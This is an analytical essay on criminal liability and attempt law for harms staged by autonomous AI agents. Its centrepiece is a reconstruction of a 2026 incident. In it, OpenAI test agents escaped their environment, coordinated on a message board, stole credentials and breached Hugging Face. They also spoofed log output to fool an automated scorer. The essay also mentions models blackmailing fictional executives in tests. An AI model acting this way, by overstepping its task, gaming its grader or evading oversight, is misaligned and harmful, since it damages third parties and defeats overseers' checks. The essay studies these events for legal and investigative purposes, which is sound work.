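# Liability and intervention points for harms staged by autonomous AI agents

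## AI agents, the people behind them, and the law of unfinished crimes

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket, whereas a chatbot can only recommend a train. Agents sometimes take steps that would be crimes if a person took them, and sometimes no person asked for those steps. Lawyers then have to work out who, if anyone, is legally responsible for the result, and engineers have to work out where someone could have stopped it. Both can learn from an old part of criminal law that covers crimes someone begins but does not finish, because an agent usually takes many steps before it causes harm, and signs of trouble may appear well before the harm does.

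### How an agent turns a goal into steps

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text. Software around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model then produces a next step. If the step needs a tool, such as one that opens a web page or runs code, the model produces a request in a set format, known as a tool call. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which produces another step. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished, a time or spending limit is reached, or a person steps in. A run is the whole series of steps one agent takes on one task.

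*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday but specifies almost none of the steps. The agent splits the goal into choosing a place, searching for rooms, booking travel and keeping to a budget. It then does these things through a browser and saves the boarding passes. It might even negotiate the price with the hotel's own agent.

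Problems can arise when the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends. The agent launches several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and did not mention copying. They note that by early 2026, leading AI companies were selling tools in which one agent starts and manages others.

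The operator cannot easily foresee all this, partly because a model's behavior can vary between runs. Just Security's guide for criminal lawyers, *Artificial Guilt?*, points out that the same model may respond differently to the same input, so a test run without problems does not guarantee that the next run will go the same way. Models also turn out to have abilities that their developers did not expect, and interaction with other changing systems makes both problems worse. A model's behavior comes from an enormous number of numerical weights adjusted in training, rather than from rules that someone wrote down, and even the developer often cannot explain a particular output. A stranger can also divert the agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that it reads (prompt injection).

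An operator can often foresee the kind of trouble an agent might cause, even without foreseeing the particular step. The Law Commission describes a developer's test of 16 models in a fictional company, where some of them blackmailed fictional executives even when expressly told not to. Such a staged test is decent evidence that this can happen, though poor evidence of how often it happens in real offices. An operator who has read about the test will find it harder to claim to have been surprised.

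### Who may stand behind a run

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent, and the user is the person who gives it the task. One party may be all three, as when an AI company uses its own agent for its own research. The guide in Just Security uses "operator" only for a company that both creates a model and offers it to users, and "integrator" for a company, such as a bank, that builds someone else's model into its customer service. Here "operator" covers both, because both can shape what the model does for users and watch how they use it.

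There may be a longer chain behind these three. The Law Commission lists the stages as collecting training data, training the model, designing the product around it, further training for a special task, testing, release and monitoring. A different company in a different country may handle each stage. The firm that can shut the agent down may have had little say in its design, and the behaviour that did the damage may have been shaped by data another firm prepared long before.

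Developers also let outside firms and public institutes test their models to find out what the models can do, including what harm they can do. During a test, the outside tester is in effect the operator, and often the user too. It may deliberately switch off safeguards and tell the agent to attack a practice target. The log of such a run can look much like the log of a crime, so whoever judges it needs to know what the tester had permission to attack.

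The last party is a human the agent hires. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls these people "taskers". An agent with a user's card details or login can post a job on a labour platform, message the worker and pay at the end, so it can act in the physical world without a robot. Krook's example is RentAHuman, a site where agents offer people paid errands. One listing, from February 2026, asked for someone to meet the agent's user at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook concedes that the site is opaque and that some of its users call it a scam, so the example shows little more than that the arrangement is technically possible. Still, a tasker who carries a parcel or photographs a building may not know what the errand is for.

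### Guilty act, guilty mind

Most crimes require both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). A guilty act is forbidden conduct or a failure to do something the law demands, and a guilty mind is a blameworthy mental state at the time of the act. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template statute that many American states have drawn on, sorts mental states into four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

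Take a man who burns rubbish in his garden near his neighbour's wooden fence.

- **Purpose:** he lights the fire in order to destroy the fence.
- **Knowledge:** he only wants to be rid of the rubbish, but he has heaped it against the fence and is practically certain that the fence will burn too.
- **Recklessness:** he sees the wind carrying sparks toward the fence and keeps the fire going anyway.
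- **Negligence:** the wind never crosses his mind, though it would have crossed the mind of any sensible person.

The damage to the fence is the same in all four cases, but the offences the man may have committed differ, because each offence requires a minimum state of mind. Recklessness also requires that the risk was unreasonable, since everyone who drives a car knowingly takes some risk. Most ordinary federal crimes in the United States require knowledge, according to the guide in Just Security. The defendant must have known the facts, but need not have known that he was breaking the law. Prosecutors can sometimes meet this requirement by proving wilful blindness, which means that the person deliberately avoided learning the facts. A few offences, known as strict liability offences, require no guilty mind.

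When an AI agent carries out an act, the people behind it may not have the state of mind that the offence requires. Suppose a company lets an AI system write to its investors, and the system sends them false statements because it has learned that falsehoods bring in more money. No employee reads the letters before they go out. The Law Commission considers this case under an English offence that covers false statements made knowingly or recklessly to induce investment. The company did not know of any particular falsehood, so it committed the offence only if it was reckless, meaning that it was aware the system might send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Commission thinks this may be difficult to prove. There may therefore be no crime, even though the investors have lost their money.

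### Why nobody can charge the agent

A legal person can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, so it can sue, be sued and be prosecuted. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but an AI system is property. Mukherjee and Chang compare it to an animal, since the victim of a dog bite sues the owner rather than the dog. American courts have also refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent.

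A criminal charge against an AI agent would also fail because current law does not recognise a guilty mind in software. A company has no mind either, so courts attribute an employee's state of mind to it. If an agent carried out the act and no employee knew about it, there may be no guilty mind to attribute.

Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, as well as in bodies of water, the weather and plants, among other things. England has reached the same position without a statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction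 Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final statement on harms from AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and concludes that existing private law can generally deal with the harm.

No AI system has legal personhood today, though scholars have proposed treating agents themselves as bearers of intent or duty. The nearest thing to an exception is the decentralised autonomous organisation, which conducts some or all of its business through software on a blockchain. The Marshall Islands may recognise one as a legal person, and Wyoming lets one form as a limited liability company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this status belongs to the organisation, not to any autonomous system inside it. It also cites the legal scholar Shawn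 Bayern's argument that the rules of an ordinary limited liability company could bind it to follow an algorithm. Software would then direct the company without any new legislation, but the company would still be the defendant.

So a court has to look for a person or company to hold responsible, and this can go wrong in two ways. The first is that everyone blames the machine. California has partly prevented this since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports, though the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The second is that the person closest to the harm gets the blame. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead.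 Mukherjee and Chang use the case to warn that the nearest person may take the blame regardless of how much control she had. It is not their best example, because the driver had been watching a streamed television show at the time, but the concern is reasonable for anyone whose job is to supervise an agent.

### Crimes that need no harm

People can be guilty of a crime before anyone is harmed. Attempt requires an intent to commit a crime and conduct that goes beyond preparation. Courts have several tests for where preparation ends. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and some statutes also require that one of them do something to advance the plan. Solicitation is trying to get another person to commit a crime. Lawyers call all three "inchoate", meaning unfinished.

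Attempt became a general crime only in the nineteenth century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), a survey of federal law for members of Congress. Every US state now has a general attempt law. Congress has never passed one, but it has outlawed attempts offence by offence, so attempting almost any common federal crime is also a federal crime, nearly always with the same maximum penalty as the completed one. The general federal solicitation statute covers only violent felonies against people or property.

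Attempt is likely to be the most important of the unfinished crimes for AI agents. Conspiracy requires two offenders and solicitation requires another person to solicit, and an agent is not a person. A user who plots a theft with only an agent would therefore seem to have committed neither crime, however detailed the plan, though he may well have attempted the theft.

There are two reasons to punish an unfinished crime even when it has harmed nobody. The first is that the actor has shown himself to be dangerous. A man who shoots at his enemy and misses differs from a murderer mainly in how well he shot, and he may try again. The second is that the police need grounds to step in early. If breaking into a shop were a crime only once goods had been taken, an officer who found a man levering open the back door at night would have to wait for him to steal something before stopping him.

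When an AI agent is involved, the two reasons for punishing unfinished crimes, the offender's dangerousness and the need to step in early, do not always apply together. Dangerousness can justify punishment only when it belongs to a person, and a run that nobody steered toward harm may reveal a dangerous system but no dangerous person. An operator can halt its own agent at any point without suspecting a crime, but the police still need legal grounds to arrest the user or seize the computers. The right moment to stop a run may therefore come long before anyone has committed an offence.

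### Criminal and civil liability

Criminal liability is only half of the picture. The state normally brings a criminal case, and the penalty can be prison. The injured person or company brings a civil case, usually for money. The standard of proof differs as well. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant in England need only win on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. (American lawyers call their equivalent the preponderance of the evidence.)

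A civil claim also usually requires damage. In negligence, the standard claim for accidents, the claimant has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused actual harm. But a claimant can sue for trespass to land without showing any loss, and a judge can sometimes forbid a threatened wrong before it happens.

An agent's run can therefore create criminal liability without liability in negligence, or the reverse. Suppose a user tells an agent to steal the money in a stranger's bank account, and an operator halts the agent one step before it empties the account. A prosecutor may have a good case for attempted theft, but the stranger probably has no negligence claim because they have lost nothing. If instead nobody intended a theft and the agent emptied the account, there is no criminal attempt, because attempt requires intent, but the stranger has lost money and can sue whoever was careless.

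In July 2026 OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anyone who has to judge such a run, or add checks to future ones, needs to work out when preparation ended, who is responsible for it, and where someone could have stopped it.

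## Reconstructing the steps an agent took

Anyone judging a run must first establish what the agent did and in what order. One log is rarely enough. It can be millions of words long, parts of it may be missing, and the victim holds separate records of what happened on its own computers. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because the victim, the operator and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of it. OpenAI, the operator, published its account in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the outside investigators found in about 1,300 of the agents' logs during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

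### From the test to the breach

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and the other was an internal research model trained to be persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they could still install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network.

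Many of the tasks were impossible because the known flaw could not be used to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators put the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Agents had misused the package server before. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on it. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. The server failed on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, built a new server without the old notes and resumed testing on 7 July. These are the main events that followed, with times in UTC:

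- 7 July: OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks.
- 8 July: Agents got around the restrictions on the package server and reached the public internet. That night one of them started a message board on the same server.
- 9 July: Agents broke into a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. Another agent asked on the board for Hugging Face login credentials.
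- 10 July: An agent found the credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- 11 July: At 04:38 a dataset that an agent had built for the purpose made a Hugging Face server hand over internal files. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time.
- 12 July: Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. At about 01:30 many of the agents stopped at once, and the investigators do not know why.
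- 13 July: Agents downloaded private source code, and Hugging Face shut them out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 July: A monitoring alert led OpenAI to start shutting the test down.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.

Neither company could have reconstructed the incident alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company could not name its operator. OpenAI had agents behaving strangely but did not know of a victim. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned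 up the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Most reconstructions depend on a match like this. An investigator looks for an item that appears in two sets of records, such as a credential, an account name or a file, and uses it to match events across them.

Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

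### Checking the numbers

News reports on the breach often cite 17,000 actions, 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. These figures are consistent with the first-hand accounts, but each covers something narrower than a reader might suppose.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gave the first figure, more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. Hugging Face could only count the actions it recovered, so the true total is probably higher. Of the actions counted, 4,914 date from 9 and 10 July, before any agent had got inside Hugging Face's production servers. The figure is therefore a poor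 measure of how many times the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The other two figures come from Wijk and colleagues. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack, some perhaps only briefly. Counting raw board entries gives a total about 17 times as large as counting complete messages and files. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus an estimated few thousand messages that the investigators could not classify.

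The two reports also differ on some details. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The difference matters little here, but it could matter to a prosecutor who wanted to charge each misuse of a credential separately.

### Six stages from goal to harm

A list of dated events is still hard to judge because it does not show what part each event played. It helps to sort the events into six stages: goal given, plan formed, means acquired, boundary crossed, target acted on and harm done. The table does this for the breach, with Hugging Face as the target.

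| Stage | What belongs here | In the breach (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given | The task, and any limits that came with it | 7 July: OpenAI tells agents to retrieve a flag by using one specified flaw |
| Plan formed | The first sign of a route to the goal that involves the target | 9 July, about 08:00: an agent finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, then asks other agents for credentials |
| Means acquired | Access, tools, information or helpers | 9 July, 08:30: agents break into the computer rented from Modal; 10 July, 09:41: an agent posts the credentials |
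| Boundary crossed | The first step outside the area where the operator meant the agent to work | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the public internet |
| Target acted on | The first step that affects the target's systems | 11 July, 04:38: a Hugging Face server hands over internal files |
| Harm done | Loss, damage or exposure | 11 July, 05:04: production credentials appear on the message board; 12 and 13 July: agents copy private data and source code |

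The dates do not follow the order of the rows. Agents left the test environment more than a day before one of them asked for Hugging Face credentials, so they seem to have settled on this target after leaving. The records do not support the conclusion that the agents escaped in order to attack Hugging Face, which an investigator might reach by assuming that the stages always come in order.

Some placements in the table are also debatable. On 10 July an agent checked that the credentials worked by using other people's accounts on Hugging Face's site, so a strict reader could say that the agents were already acting on the target that day. The table would also look different for another victim. Modal's customer lost control of its rented computer on 9 July. The break-in was itself the harm to that customer, but for Hugging Face it was only a means. Anyone judging a run with several victims should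 draw up a table for each.

Security teams divide attacks into stages in their own ways. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, groups them by what they achieve, such as getting in, gaining more privileges or taking data. These models help defenders recognise and stop intrusions. Nearly all of their detail would fit in the last four rows of the table.

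The security models barely cover the first two rows because they start from an attacker who already wants to get in. That is reasonable for a criminal gang, but here the attacker was software to which a company had given a lawful task. Somebody assessing responsibility needs to know what the task was and where the run departed from it. However, six stages are far too coarse for an engineer who has to find and close a security hole, so an investigator will usually want both the six stages and a security model. OpenAI warns that organisations should no longer expect sophisticated attacks to proceed in a straight line, and this applies to any such scheme.

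### Actions, and the gaps between them

The most basic record lists each tool call the agent made and its result. It can prove that a step happened and, if the clock was accurate, when it happened, but not what the step was for.

OpenAI's table of events puts the first message between agents on the new server at 16:01 on 8 July, when an agent created a folder there. Wijk and colleagues place the first message on the main board at about 23:00. They describe an agent that discovered it could create folders, spent about seven hours exploring whether this could help with its own task, and only then used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. The seven-hour gap suggests that both reports describe the same agent, though neither confirms it. If so, the log showed that a folder appeared at 16:01, and somebody later interpreted it as a message.

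A log can also be false, because some agents worked out how to make it show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 logs, about 7% of those they studied. In one, a command to print the word REAL appears to produce the output SPOOFTEST. Every fake they found was a small and obvious test of this kind, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps another log that the agents never reached. Still, the logs it gave the investigators did contain fakes, so it is safer to check important actions against records from the receiving system, such as the victim's record of receiving a command.

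Missing records cause more trouble than false ones. A gap in the log doesn't necessarily mean the agent did nothing, because the sealed-off environments in which the agents worked sometimes restarted, wiping recent entries. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The logs also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and they could check their method against exact times for only 20 actions.

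Whoever chooses the dates to examine can also create a gap. OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one log from before 6 July. Agents had been using message boards since May, and OpenAI acknowledges that the research model had trained during that time. Someone who read only the logs from 7 July onward would miss this history and see agents apparently inventing a message board with no precedent. The idea of leaving notes on the package server may well have come from training, in which case it reflects the developer's conduct as well as the events of that week in July.

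### Messages, and the mistake of seeing one agent

Messages between agents are good evidence of what information was available and when it became available. Once an agent had posted the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, any agent reading the board could have used them. But a message does not prove that its recipient read it or acted on it.

A name on a message also doesn't prove who wrote it. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one reported that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. They had signed only 429 messages by the end of that day, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could still trace almost any message to the run that produced it, and they found that a name usually belonged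 to a single agent.

The number of messages shows that "the agent" in early accounts was actually many agents. Hugging Face's technical timeline understandably refers to "an autonomous AI agent", since the company saw the intrusion as its target. Even people who study AI professionally were slow to recognize that there were many. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators recalls reading that agents were leaving notes for each other and assuming that the reports were garbled.

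Different agents carried out different stages of the attack. PHASEONE10841 (the agents chose their own names) started the main board and asked for credentials. An agent called 38148c found them, and the next day it found how to make Hugging Face's server release files. JAN183411 was the first to run a command on the server, and then assigned work to others. The six-stage table above therefore describes the group, since no single run includes every stage. Anyone who treats the runs as one actor will attribute everything the agents wrote to that actor, and so will interpret one agent's actions using what another agent knew.

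Merging also hides the exceptions. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another, 38148c itself, vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset from the hijacked computer because it considered this social engineering (deceiving a person to gain access).

The 700 agents did not reach the same decision independently either. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, and they were reading the same board. While one coordinator was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. When hundreds of copies of a model agree after reading each other's messages, their agreement is weak evidence that the idea was a natural one for the task.

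### Written reasoning is not a confession

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This is the most revealing of the three records and also the easiest to misuse.

An agent's written reasoning can show which considerations it wrote down before acting. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote similar statements, although they searched only 10 to 30 logs for this question. These statements are hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

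If an employee had written those sentences, a prosecutor would read them to the jury. Coming from a model, they are much weaker evidence of why the writer acted or what it understood. The text may leave out what led the model to act, and a sentence about a rule does not establish that the model understood the rule as a person would. A court also could not convict the model. No one at OpenAI wrote the sentences, and if no one there read them at the time, they cannot show what any human there knew.

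The agents' reasoning deserves more weight than usual in this case because they worked hard to fake the results of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its reasoning was logged at all. The investigators are unsure why the agents left it undisguised, but they note that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so the models may have had little practice in making it look good. The reasoning in this incident may be more candid than the action log, though one would expect the opposite from a human suspect.

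Readers of the published account also see little of the original text, because OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 passages word for word, and the rest appear as paraphrases. No human could have read all the logs in the time available, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues complain that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face also relied on language models. A human therefore needs to read any important passage in the log itself.

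### What the agents seemed to be after

The obvious theory is that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, which is roughly how OpenAI describes the attack. What the agents took also supports this theory. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to this kind of test.

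Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they already had the answers. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to go through their logs and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They still needed a way to make a cheat look legitimate.

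The evidence for this comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives that each agent had written down, and an agent could have several:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or logs of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
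| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or logs for about 30. These numbers are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They also admit that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted other agents' logs to study the scorer. Many agents had no definite idea of how the attack would help them. I would not put much weight on the exact split, but a theory that mentions only stolen answers leaves out the motive assigned most often.

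The wording of the public accounts has since become more careful. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to one of them replaced firm claims about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

The agents' tampering with their logs is easy to misread in the same way, because a person who did this would seem to be hiding a crime from investigators. In the examples that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always wrote about fooling the automated scorer and only rarely about escaping human notice, though they did not try to alert any humans either. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI had never switched on that check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

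## Deciding when preparation has become an attempt

After putting an agent's steps in order, an investigator has to find the step, if any, at which preparation became an attempt. Whose intent counts when software takes the steps is a separate, hard question, so suppose that some person wants the crime to happen. Courts have given at least seven answers to the question of how far the conduct must go to count as an attempt.

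Where a court draws the line between preparation and attempt can decide a case. In 2002 Rocco Disanto of South Dakota hired a police officer posing as a contract killer to kill his former fiancée and her new partner. He gave the officer a photograph of her, pointed out her car and home, and said "It's a go." A jury convicted him of attempted murder, and he was sentenced to thirty years. In 2004 the state's Supreme Court reversed the convictions because it thought he had not gone beyond preparation. South Dakota had no general law against solicitation at the time, so hiring a killer was not in itself a crime there. CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a chapter of an American law school casebook, reprints the opinion alongside others that upheld the attempt charge.

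### Measuring the distance left to the crime

The oldest approach, physical proximity, depends on how close the conduct came to the completed crime. In *People v. Murray* (1859), a California man who intended to marry his niece, which the law forbade as incest, sent for a magistrate to marry them. The state's Supreme Court held that this was only preparation. In the strictest version of the test, a person attempts a crime only by taking the last step within his power, such as pulling the trigger. The rationale is that he may change his mind until then, and the law should leave him room to do so. But the police would have to wait for the shot, so most courts came to treat the last step as enough for an attempt but not necessary.

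Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a dangerous proximity test that also takes account of the size of the danger. Under this test, a court considers how near the harm was, how great it would have been and how much alarm the conduct would cause. Someone planning a murder may therefore be guilty of an attempt at an earlier stage than someone planning a petty theft. The Congressional Research Service reads the federal cases as influenced by this idea.

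The leading case is *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man who was due to carry a payroll of about $1,200 from the bank. Police arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court praised the police but held that this was not attempted robbery, because the men had never reached the person they meant to rob. An arrest requires only probable cause, so officers can lawfully step in before a prosecutor could prove an attempt. Only Rizzo had appealed, and his three companions stayed in prison for a crime that, by the court's reasoning, none of them had committed. The judges suggested that the prosecutor take their case to the governor.

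New York still uses this test. In *People v. Warren* (1985), the defendants met an undercover officer in a hotel room and agreed to buy about half a pound of cocaine. The exchange was to take place hours later in another part of town. The sellers did not yet have enough cocaine, and the buyers did not have enough money. The court held that this was not an attempt because too many contingencies remained. In *People v. Acosta* (1993), a man let a courier into his home, examined the cocaine and sent it away because it looked bad. The court held that this was an attempt because the only step left was for him to accept the drugs.

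The missing money and cocaine in *Warren* would also matter under the indispensable element test. Under this test, a defendant has not attempted a crime until he controls everything the crime requires, because until then he poses little real danger. Roy Mandujano, a Texas bar owner, made much the same argument in 1974, claiming that nobody can attempt to distribute heroin he does not have. He had taken $650 from an undercover officer for an ounce of heroin, gone out to find a supplier, and returned an hour later with the officer's money but no heroin. The federal appeals court rejected his argument and upheld his fifteen-year sentence.

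### Looking for a settled purpose

Other tests depend less on how close the person was to completing the crime than on what his conduct reveals about him. Under the probable desistance test, an attempt begins when he would probably not stop unless something stopped him. Justice Stanley Mosk came close to this test in *People v. Dillon* (1983), a California case about an armed raid on a marijuana farm. He wrote that an attempt is under way once any rational person would expect the crime to follow unless something intervened. Lumen Learning's criminal law textbook gives the example of a jewellery shop employee who returns at night, switches off the alarm and the camera, and is entering the combination of the safe when the police appear. The test's weakness is that a court has to guess what this particular person would have done next, and in practice it may rely on what most people would do.

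Under the unequivocality test, the defendant's conduct must show his criminal purpose without help from a confession. The classic statement is by the New Zealand judge John Salmond in *R v Barker* (1924). Lawyers often explain the test with a silent film of the defendant's conduct, from which a viewer must be able to tell what crime he is committing. The test is meant to avoid punishing people for words and thoughts, but it also lets some people go free when nobody doubts what they wanted. For example, a man who tells his friends he will burn down a barn and then fills a can with petrol has not committed an attempt under this test, because many drivers fill cans with petrol. The South Dakota court used a version of the test in Disanto's case. It had no doubt about his intent, but in its view neither he nor the supposed killer had begun the killing.

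Most American states now use the substantial step test from section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code. A substantial step is part of a course of conduct that the person plans to end in the crime, and it must strongly confirm his criminal purpose. The Code gives seven examples:

- lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for them or following them
- luring the victim to the place where the crime is to happen
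- scouting that place
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime or have no lawful use in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials for the crime at or near the scene, without a lawful purpose
- asking an innocent agent to carry out part of the crime

None of these is automatically an attempt, but a judge may not dismiss such conduct as legally insufficient if it strongly confirms the criminal purpose. Under the list, conduct can therefore count as an attempt much earlier. Rizzo and his companions would probably have been guilty under it, because they were searching for their victim. The drafters wanted this result because they cared more about how dangerous a person was than about how near he had come to completing the crime.

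The appeals court in Mandujano's case adopted the substantial step test for federal drug offences. The trial judge had asked the jury unusual questions after its verdict, and the answers show how jurors can distinguish one step from another. They were satisfied that Mandujano had advanced the crime by asking for and taking the $650, but not that he had made his telephone calls in order to find heroin.

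The newer wording probably doesn't change many verdicts. CALI describes experiments by the legal scholar Avani Mehta Sood in which mock jurors read "substantial step" more narrowly than "dangerous proximity", the opposite of what the drafters intended. Her participants also tended to judge a Muslim defendant more harshly than a Christian one, even where the facts pointed to innocence. They were not deciding real cases, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies heavily on inferring someone's purpose.

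England settled on different words. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person attempts an offence when, intending to commit it, he does an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The judge decides whether the evidence could support that finding, and the jury decides whether to make it. The phrase is vague, and the appeal courts have filled it in case by case:

- In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man saw that the greyhound he had backed was losing, and he ran onto the track in the hope that the stewards would declare the race void and he could recover his £18 stake. This was not attempted theft, because he had yet to ask the bookmaker for the money.
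- In *R v Jones* (1990), a man got into his rival's car and pointed a loaded, sawn-off shotgun at him. The safety catch may have been on, but the court upheld the conviction for attempted murder. Buying and shortening the gun was preparation, and pointing it was not.
- In *R v Geddes* (1996), staff found a stranger in the lavatory of a boys' school, and he left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and tape. The court quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. He had equipped himself and got into position, but he had not yet tried to commit the offence.

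Geddes's appeal would have been much weaker in most American states, where lying in wait and carrying the tools of a crime are both listed among the acts that can count as a substantial step toward committing it.

### What it means to try

Gideon Yaffe, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, argues in *Criminal Attempts* (2014) that courts keep disagreeing because they have never settled what trying is. He begins with a father who tells his daughter not to jump on the sofa. If he catches her running at it, she cannot excuse herself by saying that he never told her not to try, because the ban on jumping already covered trying to jump. Yaffe argues that a law against a crime likewise already bans attempting it.

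On his account, a person attempts a crime when his conduct is guided by an intention that commits him to every element of that crime. He can be committed to an element without wanting it. A courier who believes he is carrying cocaine, but would carry talcum for the same fee, is still trying to smuggle cocaine because he has accepted the cocaine as part of his plan. A traveller who reaches for a stranger's suitcase because he believes it is his own is not trying to steal.

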